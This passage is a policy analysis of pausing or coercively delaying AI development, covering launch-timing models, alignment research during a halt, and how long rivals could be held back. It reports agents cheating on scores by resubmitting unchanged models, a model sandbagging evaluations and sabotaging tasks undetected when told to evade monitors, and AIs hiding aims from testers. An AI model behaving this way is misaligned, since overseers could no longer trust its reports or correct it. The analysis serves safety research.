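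Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence for voluntary restraint, because OpenAI gave up a major product before the public had used it.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might help a company notice a problem sooner, but none limits how capable an AI may become, and no court can enforce the accord.

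A leading company will sometimes give up weeks of training, and even a release, when its own systems alarm it. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after an incident, and shelved the new model only after bad test results. Such restraint can work if dangerous systems fail in small ways first. It would not help with the system Yudkowsky fears, which behaves well until it is too capable for anyone to stop.

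OpenAI's pauses also did not slow its competitors, so each week of caution reduced whatever lead it had. A company in that position has a strong reason to decide that its new safeguards are good enough. By the end of November, Amodei, who had done the most to promote voluntary pacing, was asking Congress for compulsory limits on every company, including his own.

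## A simple model of waiting, racing and intervening

Suppose a careful project could launch a superintelligence today, or wait while researchers make the launch safer. People disagree about how dangerous it would be to launch, to wait or to hold rivals back by force, but the same simple algebra can combine anyone's estimates of these risks.

### When to launch

Let *h* be the hazard rate from rivals, the chance per year that one of them causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11%, because a catastrophe can happen only once. In general, the chance of getting through *T* years safely is *e*^(−*hT*).

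Let *R* be the step risk, the chance that the careful project's own launch causes a catastrophe. If research removes the same proportion of it every year, then

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × *e*^(−*λt*)

where *R*₀ is the risk today and *λ* is the rate of progress. If the risk halves every five years, *λ* is about 0.139. The project has to survive the wait and then launch safely, so its chance of success is

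*S* = *e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *R*(*T*))

Waiting slightly longer reduces the chance of surviving the wait at the rate *h*. It also raises the chance of a safe launch, at the proportional rate *λR*/(1 − *R*). It pays to wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The gain shrinks as *R* falls, and the best moment to launch comes when the two are equal:

*λR*/(1 − *R*) = *h*, which gives *R** = *h*/(*h* + *λ*)

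The best wait is ln(*R*₀/*R**)/*λ* years. If the risk is already below *R**, the project should launch immediately.

*R*₀ does not appear in the formula for *R**, so a more dangerous starting point lengthens the wait, but the project should still launch at the same level of risk. That level can be alarmingly high. If *h* is 10% a year and the launch risk halves every five years, *R** is 42%.

Damon Binder derived this condition in 2021, with *h* standing for every background danger to humanity, including nuclear weapons, bioweapons and malicious AI. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In Binder's example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by 10% a year, so humanity should launch once the risk reaches about 1%. Binder also points out that if the background danger never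 disappears, waiting forever means certain extinction, so it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous the launch remains.

An actor that cares mainly about itself will use a higher *h*. By the same formula, a government that put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Binder therefore concludes that publishing a safety technique can make the world more dangerous. If the technique lowers the launch risk from 12% to 5%, the government will launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

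Bostrom's formula for the best launch date has the same structure, but it uses ordinary mortality in place of *h* and includes a small correction for deaths that would still occur after a successful launch.

### When an intervention pays

An intervention lowers *h*, but it might cause a catastrophe itself, for example by starting a nuclear war. Let *c* be the chance of that. If it does not happen, the intervention might still end in a permanently bad regime. Let *k* be the chance of that, and count such a regime for now as a total loss. Write *S*₀ for the chance of success without the intervention and *S*₁ for the chance with it, provided that neither of these things goes wrong. Each assumes that the project picks the best launch date available. The intervention raises the overall chance of success if

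(1 − *c*)(1 − *k*) > *S*₀/*S*₁

An intervention is therefore worthwhile only if its combined risk is less than 1 − *S*₀/*S*₁. For instance, if *c* is 10% and *k* is 20%, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the combined risk is 28%. Passing this test shows only that intervening would improve the odds, not that anyone has the right to do it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the launch risk is 50% today and halves every five years, and that *h* is 10% a year. The best wait is then about 1.3 years, which raises the project's chance of success only from 50% to about 51%.

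Suppose an intervention cuts *h* to 0.5% a year for as long as necessary. The best wait becomes about 19 years, after which the launch risk is 3.5%. The chance of success rises to about 88%, so the limit on the intervention's own risk is 1 − 51/88, or about 42%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the wait, since a hazard of 0.5% a year adds up to a 9% chance of catastrophe over 19 years.

If protection lasts only five years, the project should launch when the protection ends. The launch risk is 25% by then, the chance of success is about 73%, and the intervention can carry a risk of up to about 30%. If the launch risk also halves only every 20 years, it is still 42% after five years. The chance of success is then about 57%, compared with 50% for launching today, and the intervention can carry a risk of up to about 12%.

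An intervention with a combined risk of 28% would therefore pass easily with lasting protection and narrowly with five years of it. If research were slow, it would fail badly, reducing the overall chance of success from 50% to about 41%.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time from the starting case affects the limit. "Lasting protection" means the hazard stays at 0.5% for as long as the project wants to wait.

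| Assumptions | Chance of success without intervention | Most risk worth taking for lasting protection | Most risk worth taking for five years' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (launch risk 50%, halving every 5 years; *h* = 10%) | 51% | 42% | 30% |
| Launch risk halves every 20 years | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| *h* = 2% | 72% | 18% | 7% |
| Launch risk is 10% today | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Launch risk is 90% today | 33% | 61% | 38% |

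The launch risk today makes the largest difference over the range shown. If it is 10%, the careful project can launch immediately with a 90% chance of success, so even a perfect intervention can add at most 10 percentage points. This explains much of the disagreement about pivotal acts between Yudkowsky and people who put the risk nearer 10%.

An intervention can be worth a high risk even if it is unlikely to work. If the launch risk starts at 90% and halves every 20 years, five years of protection would be worth a risk of up to 38%. But even if nothing went wrong with the intervention, it would raise the chance of success only from about 15% to 24%.

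Changes in the hazard from rivals matter most when the hazard is fairly low. At 2% a year, the project can wait almost ten years without any intervention, so it has much less reason to accept a dangerous one. In the starting case, increases above about 14% make no difference, because the project would launch today anyway.

Longer protection brings diminishing returns. In the starting case, two years of protection are worth up to about a 17% risk of a permanent regime, five years about 30% and ten years about 39%. Protection with no time limit raises this only to 42%. So anyone proposing to hold rivals back for decades has to show either that research will be slow or that the extra years will add almost nothing to that risk.

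These calculations need a value for *h*, and nobody has a reliable one. Gan collects some estimates of the total danger from AI, but they include launches by careful projects, so they are not estimates of *h*. One of them, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% over 18 months of full-speed development, from when AI automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%.

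The 75% figure, spread evenly over time, is a hazard of about 0.92 a year. Samotsvety's 2022 figure is about 0.004 a year, roughly 250 times smaller. If *h* were near the smaller number, rivals would already be less dangerous than in the protected period of the starting case, and there would be no reason to intervene. The AI Futures Project has also suggested capping the risk each company may impose, for example at 1% a month. Three companies at that cap would together produce a hazard of 0.36 a year, well above the 10% in the starting case.

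### If a bad regime is not a total loss

Counting a permanently bad regime as no better than extinction is a strong assumption. People might live fairly good lives under a government they could never remove. Suppose such a regime would keep a share *v* of the value of a good future, and would face the same risk as anyone else when it launched a superintelligence. The condition becomes

(1 − *c*)(1 − *k*(1 − *v*)) > *S*₀/*S*₁

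In the starting case, the intervention gives five years of protection and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a bad regime is worth nothing, the intervention is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a regime is below about 22%. If the regime is worth half as much as a good future, the limit doubles to about 45%. A regime could also be worse than extinction, for example if it tortured people on a vast scale and nobody could ever stop it. If it were as bad as a good future is good, *v* would be −1 and the limit would be about 11%.

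Much of the argument about *k* is therefore an argument about *v*. A libertarian and an admirer of strong government could agree on how likely emergency powers are to become permanent and still disagree about whether to take that risk.

The condition also assumes that a bad regime can come only from the intervention. But the winner of an unrestrained race might use its superintelligence to rule everyone else, and Scher and colleagues expect this danger to be greater than the danger from their treaty. If the chance of a bad regime without an intervention is *k*₀, and such a regime again counts as a total loss, *S*₀ should be multiplied by 1 − *k*₀. An intervention might then be worthwhile even if it made tyranny fairly likely, because tyranny might be even more likely without it.

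### What the model leaves out

The model assumes, as Binder's does, that the careful project could launch a superintelligence at any time. If the project needs five more years to build one, while rivals are already dangerous, it has to wait that long anyway. Five years of protection would then be worth a risk of up to about 38%, however fast alignment research goes. If nobody can build a dangerous system for five years, an intervention during that time protects against nothing, although it may be easier to organise than a later one.

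The model also assumes that the intervention doesn't affect the rate of research. A ban on training new models might leave alignment researchers with only old ones to study, and a government that seized the laboratories might drive good researchers away. If the launch risk in the starting case halved every ten years during the protected period instead of every five, the highest risk worth taking for five years of protection would fall from 30% to about 19%. If research stopped completely, even an intervention with no risks of its own would do slightly more harm than good.

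Intervening could also have the opposite effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely if one of them reaches AGI. An intervention that removes rivals might therefore let the careful project spend more on safety, which would lower its launch risk as well as *h*. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the intervention leaves alignment researchers with good models to study.

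In Gan's model, the project's own existing AI, as well as its rivals, can cause a catastrophe during the wait, and that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. An extra month of waiting is worthwhile only if that month's research reduces later danger by more than the existing AI adds. In his illustrative 18-month scenario, a month's pause does the most good at the start. After about month 16 it does harm, if research continues at its usual pace, because the AI already in use is very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. An intervention this late would have to restrict the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones.

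Other dangers continue during a delay. McAleese argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it if AI is not. The 0.5% hazard in the protected period has to cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as any rivals that escape control. If the true figure were 2%, a project with lasting protection should launch after about ten years instead of 19, and the most risk worth taking would fall from 42% to about 29%. In the model, the burst of rapid progress that Bostrom fears after a pause would do no harm because the project sees the end of its protection coming and launches in time, but a real project might get no warning.

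The model also ignores ordinary deaths during the wait, which Bostrom's life-expectancy calculations count and which often favour a shorter one.

### Rivals that react

A fixed *h* ignores that rivals respond to what they see. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask when two firms in this position would actually stop.

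Whether the firms stop racing depends on how quickly each can tell that the other has stopped. Once the technology is dangerous enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did too. If each sees the other's decision immediately, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop as well. If each learns of the other's decision too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because neither expects that its rival would follow it in stopping soon enough.

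If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other will never stop, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. At that level of trust, faster monitoring does not always help, because each firm loses less by waiting to see the other stop first. Improving monitoring can therefore make an early stop impossible before further improvement makes it possible again.

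This suggests that inspectors could sometimes reduce *h* a great deal without forcing anyone to stop, and probably at far less risk than sabotage. But inspection can only reassure rivals that want to avoid the danger, and advocates of coercion worry most about a rival that sees no danger or would race whatever the others did. A plan to intervene can also raise *h*, because rivals who learn of it may hurry to finish first, as Critch predicts.

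### Chances that move together

The inputs also depend on each other, so we can't choose the most convenient value for each. An intervention that destroys every rival data centre would reduce *h* more than export controls would, but would also be more likely to start a war. A guard strong enough to suppress every rival for 19 years would be harder to remove than one that could do so for only five. The 42% limit therefore applies to the kind of intervention that is likely to have a high *k*.

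Rivals and alignment are similarly connected, because a rival's launch is a catastrophe only if the rival's AI is unsafe. Publishing good alignment methods might therefore reduce *h* and *R* together. If so, a project could improve its odds by sharing its research while it waits, without coercing anybody. But the danger Binder pointed out would remain, because a method that makes launching safer may also lead a reckless rival to launch sooner.

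## How much alignment progress extra time would bring

A protected period is worth its dangers only if researchers use it to make a superintelligence safer. The speed of that research is an input to the model above, but people who propose delays disagree about when it would go fastest and what it would need. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most in the first months after AGI becomes possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods do not lead to a solution, so the work could take decades and might need smarter people. The AI Futures Project would hold AI near the level of the best human experts and have it do most of the research.

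### Bostrom's phases

Bostrom divides the future into Phase 1, before anyone can build AGI, and Phase 2, when somebody could deploy it but chooses to wait. He splits Phase 2 into four parts.

| Phase | Length | Safety progress | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until AGI is possible | Moderate | Researchers can study only weaker systems, and don't know which algorithms AGI will use |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast | They can test and modify the real system |
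| 2b | About a year | Fast | The easiest problems are gone, but advanced AI helps with the rest |
| 2c | Several years | Moderate, much as in Phase 1 | Harder problems cancel out the advantage of having the system |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow | Only fundamental research and entirely new designs remain |

An invented example shows why this favours a late pause. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50%, and research removes 10% of the remaining risk in each year of Phase 1, 30% during the three months of Phase 2a, and 30% during the year of Phase 2b. Five extra years of Phase 1 would lower the risk to about 30%. A 15-month pause after AGI, covering Phases 2a and 2b, would lower it to about 25%. If a government can hold rivals back only once, and not for long, it should save the attempt for Phase 2.

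An early halt isn't necessarily wasted, though. A project that had both the five years and the 15 months would reduce the risk to about 14%, or to somewhat more than that if the early work solved problems that would have been easy to solve later anyway. Phase 2d of Bostrom's scheme is also slower than Phase 1, and someone who held rivals back for 30 years after AGI would spend most of that time in Phase 2d.

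Bostrom gives reasons for this pattern but no measurements. He thinks that if death rates change sharply around the start of Phase 2, they are more likely to rise than to fall. For example, AI just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. The months when research goes fastest could therefore also be the riskiest months to wait. Bostrom also accepts that AI might advance and spread gradually, with no single moment of launch, in which case a government could easily fail to notice that those months had begun and miss the best time to pause.

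### Decades of work, and cleverer researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares have little reason to count on a burst of progress in Phase 2. Yudkowsky thinks an AI capable enough to be worth studying in this way may also be capable of deceiving the researchers. They could remove every fault they found and still be no closer to a system they could safely launch. On this view, they lack the ideas in his imagined textbook from the future, and nobody can say how long those would take to discover.

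In the model above, the launch risk falls by the same proportion every year, so each year of protection helps a little. But if alignment depends on an insight that is 30 years away, a decade of protection might achieve almost nothing on its own. And although the work is expected to take decades, decades might not be enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested genetically engineering more intelligent researchers, who could find the ideas sooner. But if the first of them were born in 2035, few would be doing research before the late 2050s. Enhancement appeals to people who don't trust AI to do the research, because it would add intelligence without relying on a machine's judgment. It would still require trusting the enhanced people, who might disagree with each other or want power for themselves.

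There may be faster routes, such as whole brain emulation (running a scanned brain as software) or, even more speculatively, strongly enhancing the intelligence of living adults. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes that accompany the AI Futures Project's scenario, estimates with "very low confidence" that emulation would take three to five years. The estimate assumes that powerful AIs do a huge amount of the work and that the project has strong government support and perhaps trillions of dollars. A halt strict enough to prevent anyone from building those AIs would therefore rule out emulation on that timescale and leave the slow, biological route.

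### Research by AIs that nobody fully trusts

Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, most of the alignment research happens during the pause at the level of top human experts. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* puts this pause at about ten years, although in the story itself only about five years pass before the handover around 2040.

Under the plan, the AIs doing the alignment research might be misaligned. Its designers hope that systems at this level will be similar enough to present ones for present methods to work fairly well, but they don't count on it. Their main safeguard is control, which means arranging things so that an AI can do little harm even if it wants to. The AIs would work inside guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious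 to human monitors, while other teams kept trying to break the security. Researchers would also deliberately create some misaligned AIs, under strict containment, to study how they behave.

These AIs would first help make AIs more trustworthy. People would rely on them for large-scale research only after that, and Alexander estimates that this research would amount to tens of billions of researcher-years. In the best case, the AIs would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove safe.

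Those billions of years overstate how much usable research there would be, because somebody has to check it. If 10,000 people spent five years checking ten billion researcher-years of work, each would have to cover 200,000 researcher-years a year. The roadmap's summary argues from this limit against building still smarter AIs at this stage, since people would have to hold them back until human understanding caught up. AIs can check each other's work, but people would then have to trust the AIs doing the checking.

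In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that ten years would probably not be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy human-level AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. He thinks three months is far too short, partly because developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat training runs with a different design. If alignment remained unsolved, Plan A would let the pause continue.

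### Estimates of risk by lead time

The same group of forecasters has given rough estimates of the danger with different amounts of time. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present race conditions. The roadmap says that even if a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to spend most of that lead on safety, a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". With Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

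If the risk were 50% without the deal and 15% after ten years of it, it would have fallen by about 11% a year. That is close to the 10% row in Bostrom's table of delays, where the recommended wait is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. But besides adding time, Plan A ends the secrecy around AI research, removes most of the pressure to race and puts the machines under heavy guard, so we can't credit the whole drop in risk to time. The risk estimates are also the judgments of a few people who work together, and they describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

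### What automated researchers have achieved

There is now some evidence on whether AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small, openly available models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

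Five AI agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score on three to five public tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

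According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly still worked in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

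For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of about six hours. However, each person had at most eight hours and could not revise a proposal after seeing how it did. The winning automated method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so random variation in the scores helped it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals, and the agents' lead over the best of the six was only 20%. Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that AI can find many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct contest between the two.

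In another of their experiments, a weaker AI worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what Plan A would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from the kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and they cover only the same ten faults.

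AI can already speed up the search for a remedy when a fault has a good test. This makes each year of extra time more productive, but researchers may also need fewer such years, and some of the work will happen without any intervention. Chen and colleagues are less confident about harder faults, which may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and they worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

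They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. None of the winning methods depended on cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

The monitors in that study could read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its chain of thought. Plan A would also monitor chains of thought. Its designers expect that without a race, companies would have no reason to hurry towards AI whose reasoning nobody can read.

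According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

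OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide. It found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, and it judges Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results may well be right, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding.

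Competition could make this worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among safety experts at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers. This design runs information through the same layers several times and can let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

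A voluntary delay could therefore leave researchers with worse tools than they have now. An intervention that kept AI models' reasoning readable would help them even if they made no new discoveries. A rule about model design might achieve this with much less disruption than a halt, if every leading company followed it.

### Whether research needs frontier systems

Anyone who accepts Bostrom's phases could object that a halt on training more capable AIs might leave alignment researchers with nothing useful to study. The roadmap adds that AIs speed up safety research more as they become more capable, so a company with a short lead should wait before using it. It recommends stopping once AIs are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, if they could be trusted to do it. The recommendation assumes that developers can control their AIs until then, though the roadmap accepts some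 risk that they will lose control.

The automated research suggests that alignment researchers could still do plenty of work during a halt. The agents used an existing model and made their discoveries on much smaller ones. At the chip speed assumed earlier, half an hour of training takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, thousands of times below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. Research of this kind could continue even under a strict halt, unless officials banned a particular method because they decided it also made AI more capable.

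Extra time could not reveal faults that present models don't have. Researchers could study deception and sycophancy because small models already show them. A tendency that appears only in AI well beyond human level would be missing from every model that researchers were allowed to use. They might anticipate it from theory or train a weaker model to imitate it, but they would be working from a guess.

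This objection gets weaker the more advanced AI is when the halt begins. Researchers limited to the models of 2020 would have had no capable AI agents to study, while those limited to the models of 2026 would have agents that can plan, cheat and sometimes hide what they are doing. To time the halt well, a government would have to judge both when models become worth studying and when they become too dangerous, and it may not get to choose the timing.

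### Knowing when alignment is solved

A protected period meant to last until alignment is solved has no natural end unless somebody can recognise a solution. Kokotajlo explains in his interview that this is difficult because a misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so tests are least likely to reveal the failures that matter most.

Bostrom's model of safety testing shows how little people might learn from ordinary tests, even if AI systems don't deceive their testers. A system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10% of the time, and a system with a 20% chance fails 20% of the time. By a simple calculation, it would take 26 tests before the safer system was at least 20 times as likely as the more dangerous one to pass them all. But the model adds a new test only when research has cut the risk by another fifth, so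 there would be fewer than 20 tests while the risk fell from 50% to 1%. Bostrom says that such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at telling tolerable risks apart.

Handing alignment research to AI may make progress harder to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of this research has no clear test of success, and a person's approval does not show that an answer is correct. AIs trained to win that approval could make systematic errors that nobody detects. People could also combine individually sound results into a mistaken case for safety, and launch a misaligned AI because of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either training AIs on easier tasks and hoping that their good work carries over, or finding better ways to supervise hard tasks, for example by breaking them into parts that people can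 check. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do either.

Delay proposals handle this in different ways. MIRI's draft treaty would rely on expert agreement and years of proven success, though success with weaker systems might not carry over to a superintelligence. Plan A would increasingly rely on the AIs' own advice. If they said in 2040 that they needed until 2100 to be sure, Alexander thinks people should give them until 2100. That makes sense only if people already have good reason to trust the AIs. A member of the AI Futures Project has conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this role may be very difficult. The hope is that many people will make progress on it during the years when AI is at roughly human level.

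In the model above, a project launches when its risk falls to a certain level above zero, so no one has to be certain that it is safe. But someone still has to estimate the risk. If experts' estimates range from 2% to 40%, the cautious experts will want to continue the halt and the others will want to end it, and more research might not resolve the disagreement.

### Measuring what a year is worth

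The most useful measurement would be how fast research reduces faults that the researchers don't know about. Auditors could train hidden faults into several models and give the models to two teams of alignment researchers with equal staff and computing power. One team would use only the methods available at the start of a year, and the other could also use methods developed during that year. The auditors would count the serious faults each team missed.

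Suppose the first team missed 40% of them. If the second missed 20%, a year of research would have halved the failures. If it missed 38%, the year would have cut failures by only 5%. If the launch risk were 30% and fell at the same rate as the failures, waiting longer would be worthwhile in the first case as long as rivals posed a hazard of less than about 30% a year. In the second case, the limit would be about 2% a year.

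A similar experiment could test whether an early halt wastes time. One team would study only last year's models, while the other would also have the newest. Both would then look for faults in a more capable model that neither had seen. If the first team did nearly as well as the second, researchers could make good use of a halt that began now. If only the second did well, Bostrom's case for waiting until better systems exist would be much stronger. If both missed nearly everything, Yudkowsky and Soares would seem more likely to be right.

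Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict the faults of each new generation of models from what people knew about the generation before. AI companies could begin with the records they already have of past generations and check how often such predictions came true, without building a more dangerous system.

These experiments would probably make research look more effective than it is. Faults that auditors plant may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own, and no model available for testing could hide its aims as well as a superintelligence. A poor result would therefore be more informative than a good one. If a year of work barely improved auditors' ability to find planted faults, a government could not expect five years of protection to make a launch much safer.

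## How long rival projects could be held back

If a government disabled every large data centre in a rival country, the rival would still have its engineers, money and probably many of its chips. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable today's leading data centres for months. Most proposals for a protected period involve years, so a government that relied on sabotage would have to keep repeating it.

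The risks of repeated attacks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each attack has a 3% chance of starting a major war. If each attack holds rivals back for two years, twenty years of protection takes ten attacks, and the chance of war is about 26%. If each holds them back for ten years, two attacks are enough, and the chance is about 6%. How long an attack holds rivals back depends mostly on whether they can rebuild in secret and how much cheaper it becomes to train a dangerous AI in the meantime.

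### What rivals cannot easily hide

Training the most capable AI takes a great many chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 GPUs and cites estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. A million chips drawing a kilowatt each would use as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so power companies would notice the demand and the site would be visible in satellite images.

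*Introducing Plan A* points out that the few companies that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Together, the two governments could therefore control nearly all new chips, but without cooperation, either could still make its own.

An intervention has to cover all the leading projects, because they are close in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into one scale of ability. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. At that rate, stopping only the leader would have gained about four months.

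### Hidden chips

Plan A's forecasters expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. If a government hid these chips and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, they estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it could run far fewer experiments and would have to train smaller models. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the forecasters had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

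Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or twice the share that Plan A's forecasters expect a cheat to hide. The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

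At the chip speed assumed earlier, 660,000 H100s working together could do 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 25 minutes. The smuggled chips went to many different buyers, so they could not work together like this. But one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s could reach the limit in about 39 days.

Export controls are a weaker test than a treaty would be. The Chinese government did not help look for the smuggled chips, and selling them was legal inside China. But a government that wanted to hide chips from a treaty's inspectors could do much more than a smuggler can.

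A cheat who can't hide enough AI chips could try to use ordinary devices instead. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across several sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it still used AI chips. Plan A's forecasters estimate that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could borrow that many unnoticed. The forecasters would consider taxing or redesigning consumer chips if production seemed likely to roughly double, which they expect in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

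### Better algorithms

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same model a hundredfold, a developer who once needed 25,000 chips would need only 250, and inspectors who can find the larger cluster may not be able to find the smaller one. How long this would take depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. Scher and colleagues use the same threefold rate in their case for a research ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain at two to six times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the writer's best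 guess is ten times, with a plausible range of two to 50. The highest estimates, 16 and 60 times a year, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/ln(*r*) years.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 4.2 years |
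| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, upper end | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

Ho and colleagues' own range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to anything from 2.8 to 7.8 years.

Unlike the lowest rate, the two highest measure catch-up, or how quickly other developers can match an existing model using less computation. MIRI's researcher took several scores on a standard index and tracked the least computation that any model released from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each one. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that outperformed one of its own from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the computation, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year.

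Critics in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly train models to do well on such tests. Many newer models also spend longer working through each answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. And the method gives estimates from about 2× to 30,000× a year, depending on the score used. The researcher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with a range of 2× to 200×. One of the sharpest critics still agreed that 3× a year was too low.

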